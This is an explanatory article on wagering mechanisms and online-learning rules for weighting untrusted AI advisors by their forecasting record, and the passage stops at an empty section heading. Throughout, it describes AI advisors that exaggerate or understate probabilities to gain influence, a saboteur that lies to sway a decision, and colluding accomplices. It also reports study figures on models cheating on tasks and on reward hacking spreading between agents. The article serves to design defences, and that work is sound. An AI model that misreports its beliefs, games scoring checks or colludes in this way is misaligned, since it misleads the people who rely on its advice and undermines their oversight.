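# Wagering Mechanisms for Weighting Untrusted AI Advisors by Track Record

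## The problem of combining advice from AI systems that may not be honest

A wagering mechanism collects probabilities from several forecasters at once. Each forecaster states how likely an event is and stakes money, credit or influence on that statement. Once the outcome is known, the stakes move from those who forecast badly to those who forecast well. This suits a decision maker who consults several AI systems and cannot look inside them to check whether they are honest, but can observe outcomes and keep a record of who was right. The mechanism must reward honest reporting, and an advisor that reports badly or dishonestly must lose its influence before it does serious harm.

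Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, describe the situation as a series of rounds, one for each yes-or-no question. In every round each advisor holds a belief, which is the probability it privately assigns to the event, and sends a report, which is the probability it states. The decision maker sees only the reports. It turns them into one forecast, observes what happens, and adjusts how much each advisor counts in the next round. (In the literature on machine learning the advisors go by the name of "experts" and the decision maker by that of "learner", even where some of the experts know nothing.)

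### Pooling the reports

Suppose a company is about to install a software update and asks three AI advisors, A, B and C, how likely the update is to cause an outage. After earlier questions, their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An advisor's weight is its share of influence on the combined forecast, and the weights sum to 1. A reports 0.8, B reports 0.6 and C reports 0.1.

The simplest way to combine these is a linear pool: multiply each report by its advisor's weight and add up the results. With πᵢ for the weight of advisor i and pᵢ for its report, the pooled forecast is

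p̄ = Σᵢ πᵢpᵢ = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.60.

In a linear pool, an advisor acting alone can move the forecast by at most its weight. A and B together contribute 0.58, so C can put the forecast anywhere between 0.58, by reporting 0, and 0.78, by reporting 1. A, with a weight of 0.5, has a range two and a half times as wide. Reducing a bad advisor's weight therefore caps the damage it can do in the next round, whatever it reports.

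To adjust the weights, the company needs to measure how wrong each report was. The usual measure is the squared loss, (p − r)², where r is 1 if the outage happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Weight | Report | Loss if there is an outage | Loss if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Pooled forecast | | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

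The company could also pick one advisor at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follow its report. Freeman and colleagues use this rule for much of their analysis. Here its expected loss is 0.23 with an outage and 0.43 without, in both cases 0.07 higher than the pool's. Because squared loss is convex, the loss of an average never exceeds the average of the losses, so the pool is at least as good whatever the advisors report.

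### Why an honest report scores best

Squared loss has a second property, and the whole subject rests on it. Say that A really does believe 0.8. By its own lights there is an 80% chance that it will suffer a loss of (1 − p)² and a 20% chance that it will suffer p². If it reports 0.8, it expects

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

If the advisor exaggerates and reports 1, its expected loss is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. If it hedges towards B and reports 0.6, its expected loss is also 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20. For any belief b and report p, the expected loss is b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The advisor cannot change the first term. The second is the extra loss from misreporting, which is zero only when the report is honest.

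Under a proper scoring rule, an advisor gets its best expected score by reporting its belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. A score is a loss reversed, for instance 1 minus the loss, and the version based on squared loss is called the Brier score. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) relies on the fact that the expected Brier score falls steadily as the squared distance between report and belief grows, so a small lie lowers it only slightly and a large lie lowers it much more.

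Many natural-looking measures don't make honest reporting an advisor's best strategy. One example is absolute loss, the distance between the reported probability and the outcome. An advisor that believes an event has probability 0.8 expects an absolute loss of 0.32 if it reports 0.8, but only 0.20 if it reports 1. A company that scored its advisors this way would reward them for overstating their confidence.

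A proper scoring rule gives an advisor an incentive to report what it believes, but it does not make that belief accurate. Luck also strongly affects the loss on any one question, because the expected loss includes the term b(1 − b). An honest advisor that correctly puts the probability at 0.8 will still take a loss of 0.64 one time in five.

### Three kinds of untrusted advisor

C's report of 0.1 sits far from the other two, and nobody can tell from the number alone why.

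C may be incompetent. In that case, its estimate is 0.1 because it has poor information or reasons badly, and it reports that estimate honestly. Incentives for honesty would not improve its advice. The company only has to notice that C's losses are high and shift weight to other advisors.

Or C may want more influence. It might estimate 0.5 but report 0.1 because a lone dissenter who turns out to be right will rise sharply in the ranking. Human forecasters have the same motive. Freeman and colleagues cite the Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting contest. The team gave its top 2% of forecasters the title "Superforecasters" and perks such as paid conference travel. They also cite the website FiveThirtyEight, where pollsters' published ratings correlate with their weight in the site's polling averages. Luo and colleagues warn that independent language-model services have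 a reason to exaggerate their confidence if a system weights models by how confident they claim to be.

Advisors competing for influence can gain by lying even under a proper scoring rule, because influence depends on how each one scores relative to the others. Suppose ten advisors all believe an event has probability 0.6, and the one with the lowest squared loss wins a prize, with ties broken by lot. If all ten report honestly, each has a one in ten chance of winning. If one reports 0.7 while the other nine report 0.6, it wins whenever the event happens, so it believes it has a 60% chance of winning. Weights that must sum to 1 cause a milder form of the same problem, because each advisor's share depends on everyone's losses. Freeman and colleagues show that multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm, sometimes rewards an advisor for misreporting even under squared loss. Their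 remedy borrows from the weighted-score wagering mechanism (WSWM), which pays each advisor according to how its score compares with the wager-weighted average.

Finally, C may want a particular decision. It believes 0.9 but reports 0.1 because it wants the company to install the update anyway. The prospect of losing score, and therefore weight, deters such an advisor only if it values its future influence more than this one decision.

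The proven guarantees do not cover these advisors equally. Incentive compatibility, as Freeman and colleagues define it, means that an advisor maximises its expected weight on the next question by reporting its belief, whatever the others report and whatever has happened before. This gives the influence seeker a reason to report honestly, but only as far as it cares about its influence on the next question. It does not address incompetence, and it does not ensure honesty from an advisor that mainly cares about the decision. The other main guarantee, which concerns regret, holds for any reports, including malicious ones.

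### Regret

A raw record of hits says little about a forecaster, because questions differ so much in difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the point with sunrise: a perfect hit rate on whether the sun will come up tomorrow impresses no one. Forecasters can only be compared with one another on the same questions. Regret applies this idea to the decision maker. It is the decision maker's total loss minus the total loss of the single best advisor in hindsight. Over T questions, writing ℓ for the loss,

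R = Σₜ ℓ(p̄ₜ, rₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓ(pᵢ,ₜ, rₜ).

Suppose the outage happens, giving the company's pooled forecast a loss of 0.16. A, B and C then report 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for a second update, which causes no outage. If the weights have not changed, the pooled forecast is 0.30 and its loss is 0.09, bringing the company's total loss to 0.25. The advisors' total losses are 0.08 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.97 for C, so A is the best advisor in hindsight and the company's regret is 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17, or 0.085 per question. If the company had moved weight from C to A after the first outcome, its total loss and regret would have been lower.

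A method is "no-regret" if the average regret per question tends to zero as the questions accumulate. Total regret can keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of questions. If it grows with the square root of that number, for example, a hundred times as many questions bring the average down to a tenth. The guarantee is useful with untrusted advisors because it assumes so little. Freeman and colleagues let both the beliefs and the outcomes be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary. If there is one good advisor among many bad ones, the company will do nearly as well as that advisor over the long run, without knowing at the start which one it is.

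But if all the advisors are poor, matching the best of them still produces poor forecasts. The benchmark is also based on what the advisors reported, so an advisor that knew better than it reported worsens both the benchmark and the forecast. If the method is incentive-compatible and the advisors care about what it assumes they care about, they report what they believe. Low regret then means that the company does nearly as well as the best advisor's actual knowledge would have allowed.

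A more awkward limitation is that regret is a sum in which every question counts equally, and no single forecast can add more than 1 to it. An advisor could answer 999 trivial questions well, gain most of the weight, and then lie on the thousandth. The average regret would rise by at most 0.001, even if the thousandth question was the one that mattered.

### Why the problem is current

Dishonest work by AI systems is common enough to plan for, and its frequency varies widely between systems. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an AI security company's public record of safety tests, listed how often 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same test, gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer's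 name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

These figures show that many models will exploit an automated check when they find a way to, and a scoring rule is an automated check. However, the figures measure cheating on tasks, and don't measure whether models misstate probabilities.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that, across 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so when that cheat had been accepted. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of the agents that had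 earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A clean history that an advisor built up in isolation may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave alongside other agents, and several advisors may start cheating together.

The other half of the problem, having outcomes to score against, has become much easier. AI forecasters, typically language models paired with software that searches the news, now publish numerical forecasts on real questions. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from three of them, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, alongside those of human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses an ongoing benchmark that scores AI systems against elite human forecasters.

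The most detailed record comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores since the third quarter of 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 20.03 points per question. By summer 2026, the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

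The same data support unequal weights. A team of the ten best bots scored about as well as the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below them. In the spring 2026 tournament, where Metaculus picked its bot teams by their results on a separate set of questions, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. Past performance predicted future performance well enough to be worth using. Most of the gain seems to have come from leaving out the weak bots, and the data give little sign that fine distinctions among the strong ones would have added much.

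It would have been hard to tell the top bots apart by skill anyway. The winning bot in spring, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points over 288 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.2 to 22.6. The fourth-place bot averaged 16.0, with an interval from 11.7 to 20.3, so the two intervals overlap for most of their length. A company that asks its advisors about one software update a week would need more than five years to collect that many answers from each.

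## How to pay for a single forecast

A company could give every advisor a reason to report honestly by paying each one its Brier score in cash, but the bill would grow with the number of advisors. If the company rewards advisors with influence instead, the total is fixed, because the weights must sum to 1. Any weight an advisor gains for a good forecast must therefore come from what the other advisors put in.

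Kilgour and Gerchak proposed a rule of this kind in 2004. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments cancel out. But everyone had to risk the same amount, and a forecaster could gain by entering under several names. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, dealt with both problems by letting wagers differ and weighting the average score by wager. The result is the WSWM. Write mᵢ for advisor i's wager, M for the total wagered and sᵢ for the advisor's score, which a strictly proper scoring rule sets between 0 and 1. Once the outcome is known, advisor i gets back

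Πᵢ = mᵢ (1 + sᵢ − Σⱼ mⱼsⱼ / M).

With the Brier score, an advisor's payout is its wager times (1 + average loss − own loss), where the average is weighted by wager. Suppose A, B and C wager their whole weights on the question about the software update. The average loss is 0.23 if there is an outage and 0.43 if there is none.

| | Stake | After an outage | After no outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 + 0.23 − 0.04) = 0.595 | 0.5 × (1 + 0.43 − 0.64) = 0.395 |
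| B | 0.3 | 0.3 × (1 + 0.23 − 0.16) = 0.321 | 0.3 × (1 + 0.43 − 0.36) = 0.321 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 × (1 + 0.23 − 0.81) = 0.084 | 0.2 × (1 + 0.43 − 0.01) = 0.284 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) shows that the same payment breaks down into bets between pairs of advisors. Advisor j pays advisor i the amount (mᵢmⱼ/M) × (j's loss − i's loss), and a negative amount means that i pays j. After an outage, C pays 0.077 to A and 0.039 to B, and B pays 0.018 to A. On average, each pair's money goes to the advisor whose report was closer to the event's true probability, so an honest but incompetent advisor tends to lose money to better ones. If the true probability of an outage is 0.8, for example, C can expect to lose 0.076, more than a third of its stake, on this one question.

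### Why an honest report maximises the payment

Take the wagers as given. Advisor i's report enters its payout twice, through its own score and through the average that includes that score. Collecting the two terms gives

mᵢ (1 − mᵢ/M) sᵢ,

and nothing else in the formula depends on what advisor i reports. The multiplier is positive as long as somebody else has wagered something. So the advisor maximises its expected payout by maximising its expected score, and under a strictly proper scoring rule only an honest report does that. The argument holds whatever the others report.

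Under squared loss, an advisor that believes b and reports p lowers its expected payout by mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M)(p − b)². For A, mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If A believes 0.8 and reports 1, its expected payout drops by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, from 0.555 to 0.545.

The multiplier, and with it the penalty for lying, shrinks as an advisor comes to dominate the panel, which is also when its lies move the pooled forecast most. For an advisor that holds 0.9 of the total, the multiplier is only 0.09, so the same exaggeration costs 0.0036.

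Subtracting the average gives each advisor a reason to report honestly. Dividing the pot in proportion to wager times score would also pay out exactly what came in, but an advisor's report would then change the denominator too, and an honest report would not always maximize its expected payout. Lambert and colleagues regard that version as approximately truthful in a large group, where no single report moves the denominator much, but a panel of three is not a large group.

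### What else a designer may want

Truthfulness is one of several properties that the literature asks of a wagering mechanism.

| Property | What it requires | WSWM |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance | Payouts add up to exactly what the advisors wagered | Yes |
| Anonymity | Payouts depend on reports and wagers, not on who made them | Yes |
| Individual rationality | By its own belief, an honest advisor does not expect to lose | Yes |
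| Normality | If a new report raises one advisor's expected payout, it raises nobody else's | Yes |
| Sybilproofness | Splitting a wager among several identities gains nothing | Yes |
| No arbitrage | No advisor can lock in a profit whatever the outcome | No |
| Pareto optimality | No two advisors would still want to bet against each other afterwards | No |

Budget balance keeps the weights summing to 1. Individual rationality matters most with outside services, which can refuse to take part; a company that runs its own models can make them answer. Under the Brier version, an honest advisor expects a profit equal to its wager times the weighted average squared distance between its belief and all the reports. That comes to 0.055 for A, 0.021 for B and 0.064 for C. The pot cannot grow, so all three can expect a profit only because they disagree.

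Normality can be a problem when advisors are untrusted, because whatever an advisor loses by deliberately reporting badly goes to the other advisors, one of whom may be an accomplice. B's gain of 0.021 in both outcomes is an example of arbitrage. Chen, Devanur and colleagues found in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that any report within a certain range earns a guaranteed profit.

Lambert and colleagues proved in 2008 that there is very little room for a formula that keeps the five good properties and adds the missing two. Any deterministic mechanism with smooth payouts that is budget-balanced, anonymous, truthful, normal and sybilproof must be a WSWM. The designer can choose only the strictly proper scoring rule, which may vary with the total amount wagered. Individual rationality follows from these properties.

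In the proof, truthfulness and normality together rule out any interaction between reports, so an advisor's payout must be a proper score of its own report minus proper scores of everyone else's. For equal wagers, anonymity and budget balance then leave only Kilgour and Gerchak's rule. Sybilproofness extends this result to unequal wagers, because the mechanism must treat A, B and C just as it would treat ten advisors who stake 0.1 each, with five reporting 0.8, three reporting 0.6 and two reporting 0.1. Continuity extends it to wagers that cannot be split into equal stakes.

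In the 2014 paper, Lambert and colleagues also show that only the Brier score makes an advisor's expected payout rise whenever its report moves closer to the true probability, from either side. If multiplying all wagers by the same factor must also leave everyone's share unchanged, the designer can choose only a constant κ between 0 and 1, which scales all the transfers. For a one-off bet, κ = 1 is the obvious choice. A smaller value puts only part of each stake at risk, which is useful over many questions.

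### Stakes that stay mostly unspent

In the example, only 0.116 of the total changes hands after an outage, and only 0.105 without one. No advisor can lose its whole stake unless it reports 0 or 1. Advisor i can lose at most a fraction of its stake equal to its own loss times (1 − mᵢ/M), and it loses that much only if every other advisor is perfectly right. An advisor that reports 0.5 therefore always keeps more than three quarters of its stake, even if it is a saboteur that believes 0.9 and reports 0.5 to play down the warning.

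Gains are also limited. An advisor can at most double its stake on one question, whereas a long shot at a racetrack can multiply a stake many times over in one race. This limit gives some protection against lucky or reckless newcomers. An advisor that starts with a weight of 0.01 needs at least six questions to reach a majority.

Economists object to the low stakes for a different reason. In *An Equivalence Between Wagering and Fair-Division Mechanisms*, Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan define a profitable side bet as one that only moves money among the participants, that everyone can cover in every outcome, and from which at least one participant expects to gain and none expects to lose. The WSWM leaves such bets unmade. In the example, A is sure of at least 0.395 and C of at least 0.084, so they could cover a side bet of 0.08 in which C pays A if there is an outage and A pays C if there is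 none. By their own beliefs, A would expect to gain 0.048 and C 0.064.

A mechanism is Pareto optimal if it leaves the advisors no side bet that they would all expect to gain from. *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering* (Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan, 2017) proves that no deterministic mechanism can be Pareto optimal, individually rational and truthful while also guaranteeing that the operator never loses money. The result holds for any number of participants, even if their wagers are equal, because two advisors who disagree must trade at some price between their reports, and at least one of them can then get a better price by misreporting its belief.

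The parimutuel consensus mechanism, an idealised form of racetrack betting, is Pareto optimal and shows the problem. It sells two kinds of contract. Outage contracts have a price of π and pay 1 if there is an outage, while no-outage contracts have a price of 1 − π and pay 1 if there is none. Advisors who report more than π spend their whole stake on outage contracts, and those who report less spend it on no-outage contracts. An advisor who reports exactly π buys enough of whichever contract is short to make the two totals equal. With the reports of A, B and C, the price settles at 0.6, which is B's report. A's stake of 0.5 buys 0.833 outage contracts and C's stake of 0.2 buys 0.5 no-outage contracts, so each could lose its whole stake. B buys the missing 0.333 no-outage contracts at a price it considers fair, so it expects no profit.

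If B reports 0.65 while still believing 0.6, the price moves to 0.65 and B buys 0.198 no-outage contracts at 0.35 each. B believes each contract is worth 0.40, so it expects to gain about 0.01 by lying.

Freeman and Pennock (2018), in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, added simulated wagers to 1,643 sets of forecasts from an online sports contest and checked how often a forecaster could profit by lying. With very unequal wagers, 0.07% of forecasters could, and with equal wagers none could. But each set held between 64 and 1,574 forecasts, so this is little reassurance to a company with three advisors, as the example shows. The double clinching auction, the 2017 paper's compromise, stays truthful and comes close to Pareto optimality, but it makes no trades with fewer than four participants.

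### Adding chance

The impossibility result covers only deterministic mechanisms, so a randomized one can avoid it. Lambert and colleagues had already suggested tossing a coin after the reports are in. On heads the ordinary scoring rule applies, and on tails an advisor scores 1 if its report was on the right side of one half and 0 otherwise. Honest reporting remains optimal. The tails rule increases what an advisor can lose, so after an outage C would keep 0.04 instead of 0.084. C would still not lose everything, because the mechanism compares its score with an average that its own bad score lowers.

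*Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2019) replaces the fixed payouts with a lottery. Each advisor gets tickets in proportion to its WSWM payout, and the holder of one ticket drawn at random takes the whole pot. After an outage, A wins the pot with probability 0.595, B with probability 0.321 and C with probability 0.084. Expected payouts are the same as before, so advisors still do best on average by reporting honestly. Since any advisor may lose its entire stake, nothing is left over for side bets, and B no longer has a sure profit. The lottery satisfies every property in the table above, but B still profits on average in both outcomes, and the average is what matters over many questions.

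The lottery may be acceptable for paying out money, but it is a bad idea for assigning influence, because a single question would give one advisor all the influence on the panel. After an outage, there is an 8.4% chance that this advisor would be C. Chen and colleagues suggest running the lottery only some of the time and the plain WSWM otherwise, but that only makes this outcome less frequent.

Their other proposal, surrogate wagering, spreads the randomness more evenly. The mechanism scores each advisor against its own randomly corrupted copy of the outcome, then corrects the score so that on average it equals the ordinary score. Suppose the copy is wrong with probability 0.2, an outage occurs, and A's ordinary score would be 0.96. If A's copy correctly shows an outage, A scores (0.8 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.36)/0.6 = 1.16. If not, it scores 0.16. The average is 0.8 × 1.16 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.96,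 the same as the ordinary score. One version of the mechanism is Pareto optimal. It first splits the advisors into random pairs, then sets the error rate so that at least one advisor in each pair could lose everything.

In simulations with 2 to 50 participants, Chen and colleagues (2018, full version) found that the lottery moved more than 80% of the money wagered. Surrogate wagering in pairs moved less, but with much smaller swings, and accurate forecasters were more likely to come out ahead. A decision maker who wants weights to reflect skill has little reason to accept even those swings, because the plain WSWM can keep moving money over later questions if it moves too little on one.

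### Advisors that care about risk

The truthfulness proof assumes that an advisor wants the highest expected payout and is indifferent to how much the payout varies. Lambert and colleagues defend this assumption for small stakes, noting that racetrack bettors value money roughly in proportion to its amount over the range they usually bet.

An advisor may not value influence in proportion to its weight. Suppose the company makes any advisor whose weight passes 0.6 its lead advisor, and A wants only that promotion. If A honestly reports 0.8, its weight reaches 0.595 at best, so it has no chance. If it reports 0.86 and there is an outage, its weight ends up just above 0.6, so by its own belief exaggerating gives it an 80% chance of promotion. A cautious advisor would instead understate its probability. If A valued its final weight logarithmically, so that halving it was as bad as doubling it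 was good, its best report would be about 0.74. An AI advisor's attitude to risk depends on its training, which is unlikely to have made it exactly risk-neutral.

The first remedy is to avoid thresholds, so that the benefits of weight rise smoothly with weight. The second is to reward advisors with lottery chances. If there is only one prize, an advisor can only try to raise its probability of winning. Its attitude to risk doesn't matter, because there are no larger or smaller prizes to trade off. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) studies contests of this kind, and its method of turning scores into chances of winning was the model for the wagering lottery.

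A lottery also fixes the contest described earlier, in which one of ten advisors gained by reporting 0.7 instead of its belief of 0.6. If all ten hold equal stakes and receive tickets in proportion to their WSWM payouts, the same misreport lowers that advisor's chance of winning from 10% to 9.91%. For the reason given above, the prize cannot be influence over the forecast. A service contract for the firm behind the advisor would work if the firm trusts the draw and the advisor prefers winning the contract to getting a particular decision.

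### Advisors that learn from one another

The theory also assumes that beliefs are immutable, meaning that an advisor does not change its mind because of what others report or wager. Human bettors often "agree to disagree", but AI advisors may be quicker to defer. In Vaid's experiments with teams of agents, one agent's visible work could strongly affect another's conduct.

Suppose C sees the reports of A and B before it answers, and moves from 0.1 to 0.5. Its new report is honest and consistent with the WSWM's incentives. But the pooled forecast rises from 0.60 to 0.68, because the company now counts A's and B's information twice and has lost whatever C knew. The company can prevent this by collecting all reports before revealing any.

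Sealed reports do not settle the matter completely, since an advisor may still reason about what the others probably know. Lambert and colleagues worked out what happens if all advisors start from the same prior and update rationally. In equilibrium, with X equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, advisor i reports

pᵢ = (its belief) − Cov(mᵢ/M, X) / (1 − E[mᵢ/M]),

where the covariance and the expectation are conditional on what the advisor knows. The bias arises because a report affects the payout more when the total wagered is large. If large totals tend to go with one outcome, the advisor leans towards that outcome. In their example an event has even odds, and one well-informed participant bets heavily only when it knows that the event will not happen. An ignorant participant should then report 0.494 instead of 0.5.

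So the distortion is small and shrinks in proportion to the number of participants. It disappears if wagers do not depend on what advisors know about the current question. This holds when wagers are weights carried over from earlier questions, but not when advisors choose a stake for each question, as language models do in WALLA.

Payouts also leak information, because A can work out the average loss from its own loss and payout. If A and B tell each other their losses, they can calculate C's loss exactly. Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, hide individual reports by replacing the scores in the average with random numbers whose expected values equal those scores. At one setting they consider reasonable, changing one participant's report alters the probability of any given payment to another by a factor of at most about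 2.7, and expected profits shrink to 63% of their usual size. However, payouts then add up to the amount wagered only on average. This doesn't work for weights that must sum to 1, so the company is better off keeping the weights secret.

When advisors learn from one another, individual rationality is harder to preserve than truthfulness. An advisor that respects its rivals should take their willingness to bet against it as a sign that they know something. Under the conditions of a theorem by Milgrom and Stokey, fully rational participants with a common prior would not bet at all. Lambert and colleagues therefore consider a subsidy. One form, in which the company participates with its own stake and estimate, is useful even when advisors cannot refuse to bet.

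Suppose the company stakes 1 on a base rate of 0.3, A, B and C stake another 1 between them, and the true probability is 0.8. A can expect to win 0.0625 from the company, and C can expect to lose 0.024 to it. An advisor gains from the company only by being more accurate than the base rate. Without such a benchmark, a WSWM compares advisors only with one another, so three advisors that all made the same bad forecast would keep their full stakes.

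## How to turn payments into influence over many questions

The WSWM determines payments for a single question. A company that consults the same advisors every week also needs a rule for updating the weights of A, B and C after each question, so that the weights reflect their track records. Machine learning has had good rules of this kind since the early 1990s, but their inventors assumed that advisors would report honestly regardless of the effect on their weights.

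### Why multiplicative weights reward exaggeration

Under the standard rule, multiplicative weights, every advisor starts with some credit. After each question, the company multiplies an advisor's credit by 1 − η × loss, where η is a learning rate of at most one half. A perfect forecast leaves the advisor's credit unchanged, and the worst possible one reduces it by a fraction η. Because credit can only shrink, the company divides each advisor's credit by the total to get weights that sum to 1.

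With η = 0.1, an outage leaves A with 0.5 × 0.996 = 0.498, B with 0.2952 and C with 0.1838. These sum to 0.977, and dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.5097, 0.3021 and 0.1881.

The division gives advisors a reason to misreport their beliefs. Freeman and colleagues show this with an advisor that believes an event has probability 0.5 while all its rivals report 0. Say there are ten advisors with one point of credit each, and η is 0.1. If the event happens, the nine rivals lose a tenth of their credit and the total drops to about 9.1. If it doesn't, they lose nothing and the total stays near 10. A point of credit is therefore a larger share of the total when the event happens, so the tenth advisor benefits from reporting slightly more than 0.5, which leaves it with more credit in that case and less in the other. Its best report is about 0.52, or about 0.62 when η is 0.5.

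An advisor generally gains by shifting its report towards the outcome on which its rivals would score badly. In this case, that means exaggerating its disagreement with them. The gain is small. At η = 0.5, exaggerating raises the advisor's expected weight from 0.1257 to 0.1266, and at η = 0.1 the increase is about four millionths.

### Advisors that care about credit instead of share

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies advisors that want as much credit as possible before the division, and so have no reason to care how their rivals do. These advisors do best by reporting truthfully exactly when the factor that multiplies their credit is a proper scoring rule. Since 1 − η × (squared loss) is a proper scoring rule, multiplicative weights with squared loss work unchanged. Even a group that pools its credit gains nothing from lying together, because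 its expected credit is the sum of its members' expected credits.

The hard case in Roughgarden and Schrijvers's model is a decision maker who judges forecasts by absolute loss, as FiveThirtyEight mainly did when it rated pollsters. If credit also follows absolute loss, advisors round their reports to 0 or 1. In one example, two advisors believe 0.49 and 1 but report 0 and 1, so an equally weighted pool gives 0.5 instead of 0.745. Updating credit by a proper rule restores honesty, but credit then no longer measures the loss the decision maker cares about. Roughgarden and Schrijvers's best randomized algorithm guarantees only that its loss is at most 2.62 times the best advisor's in the long run. They also prove that, with absolute loss, no algorithm of the usual kind can make average regret approach zero, whether it is truthful or not.

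The problem was smaller in their simulations. With ten advisors and 10,000 questions, the standard rule with rounded reports settled at 1.15 to 1.2 times the best advisor's loss, while the truthful rules were below 1.05 times by question 2,000. A company that can choose its loss measure can avoid the problem entirely by using squared loss.

Whether advisors care about their own total credit or their share of everyone's credit depends on how the company rewards credit. If the company paid a fee per point out of its own budget, Roughgarden and Schrijvers' model, in which advisors care about total credit, would fit. Freeman and colleagues object that the model doesn't fit influence, because doubling everyone's credit wouldn't change any advisor's influence on the forecast. When the reward is influence, the company needs an update rule under which advisors maximize their expected share by reporting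 truthfully.

### Weight as currency

Freeman and colleagues get one by treating weight as money. An advisor's weight on this question is its stake, and whatever the wagering mechanism pays back is its weight on the next. If Γ is the mechanism, pₜ the reports, πₜ the weights and rₜ the outcome, then

πₜ₊₁ = Γ(pₜ, πₜ, rₜ).

Because the mechanism is budget-balanced, the company never has to divide by a total that depends on the outcome. A lie could therefore raise an advisor's expected weight only if it also raised the advisor's expected payment in a one-off bet, which a truthful mechanism rules out. The same argument applies to any truthful, budget-balanced mechanism whose payments are never negative.

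Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, point out that any truthful rule that computes new weights from the current weights, the reports and the outcome is a wagering mechanism of this sort, whether or not it was designed as one. The characterization by Lambert and colleagues therefore applies to such learning algorithms too, and a designer who accepts its conditions can choose little beyond the scoring rule and the fraction of each stake to put at risk.

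That fraction matters a great deal. Suppose advisors stake their whole weight, and one of them is confidently wrong while the others are perfectly right. Its loss is 1 and the weighted average loss equals its own weight π, so the WSWM pays it π × (1 + π − 1) = π². Three such misses in a row take a weight of 0.1 to 0.01, then to 0.0001, then to 0.00000001. Since no advisor can more than double its weight on one question, it would need at least 24 questions to get back to 0.1, and the company would largely ignore it during that time even if it were the best advisor on the panel.

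Freeman and colleagues therefore stake only a fraction η of each weight, at most one half, and leave the rest alone. This is the Weighted-Score Update, or WSU:

πᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = η × (WSWM payment to i) + (1 − η) × πᵢ,ₜ = πᵢ,ₜ(1 − ηLᵢ,ₜ),

where Lᵢ,ₜ is the advisor's loss minus the weighted average loss. With η = 0.1, the three misses take the advisor from 0.1 to only 0.075. Honesty survives the change, because an advisor can't influence the part it doesn't stake and the WSWM makes honesty optimal for the part it does.

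In the running example, the average loss after an outage is 0.23. A's new weight is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × (0.04 − 0.23)) = 0.5095, and the other weights are calculated the same way.

| | Before | WSU, outage | Multiplicative weights, outage | WSU, no outage | Multiplicative weights, no outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5095 | 0.5097 | 0.4895 | 0.4890 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3021 | 0.3021 | 0.3021 | 0.3022 |
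| C | 0.2 | 0.1884 | 0.1881 | 0.2084 | 0.2088 |

The two rules barely differ because WSU is multiplicative weights with relative loss in place of plain loss. Mortazavi and colleagues note that WSU also coincides with ML-Prod, an algorithm from 2014, if all advisors share one learning rate. ML-Prod was not designed to encourage honest reporting.

Both rules also change the advisors' influence slowly. On the second update, A, B and C reported 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and no outage followed. The new weights move the pooled forecast for that update from 0.300 to 0.298 and cut the company's regret over the two questions from 0.170 to 0.169.

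Staking less also weakens the deterrent. When A staked everything, exaggerating from 0.8 to 1 lowered its expected weight by 0.01. Under WSU with η = 0.1, the same lie lowers it by 0.001. Even a slight interest in something else could outweigh an incentive that small.

### Why the regret stays small

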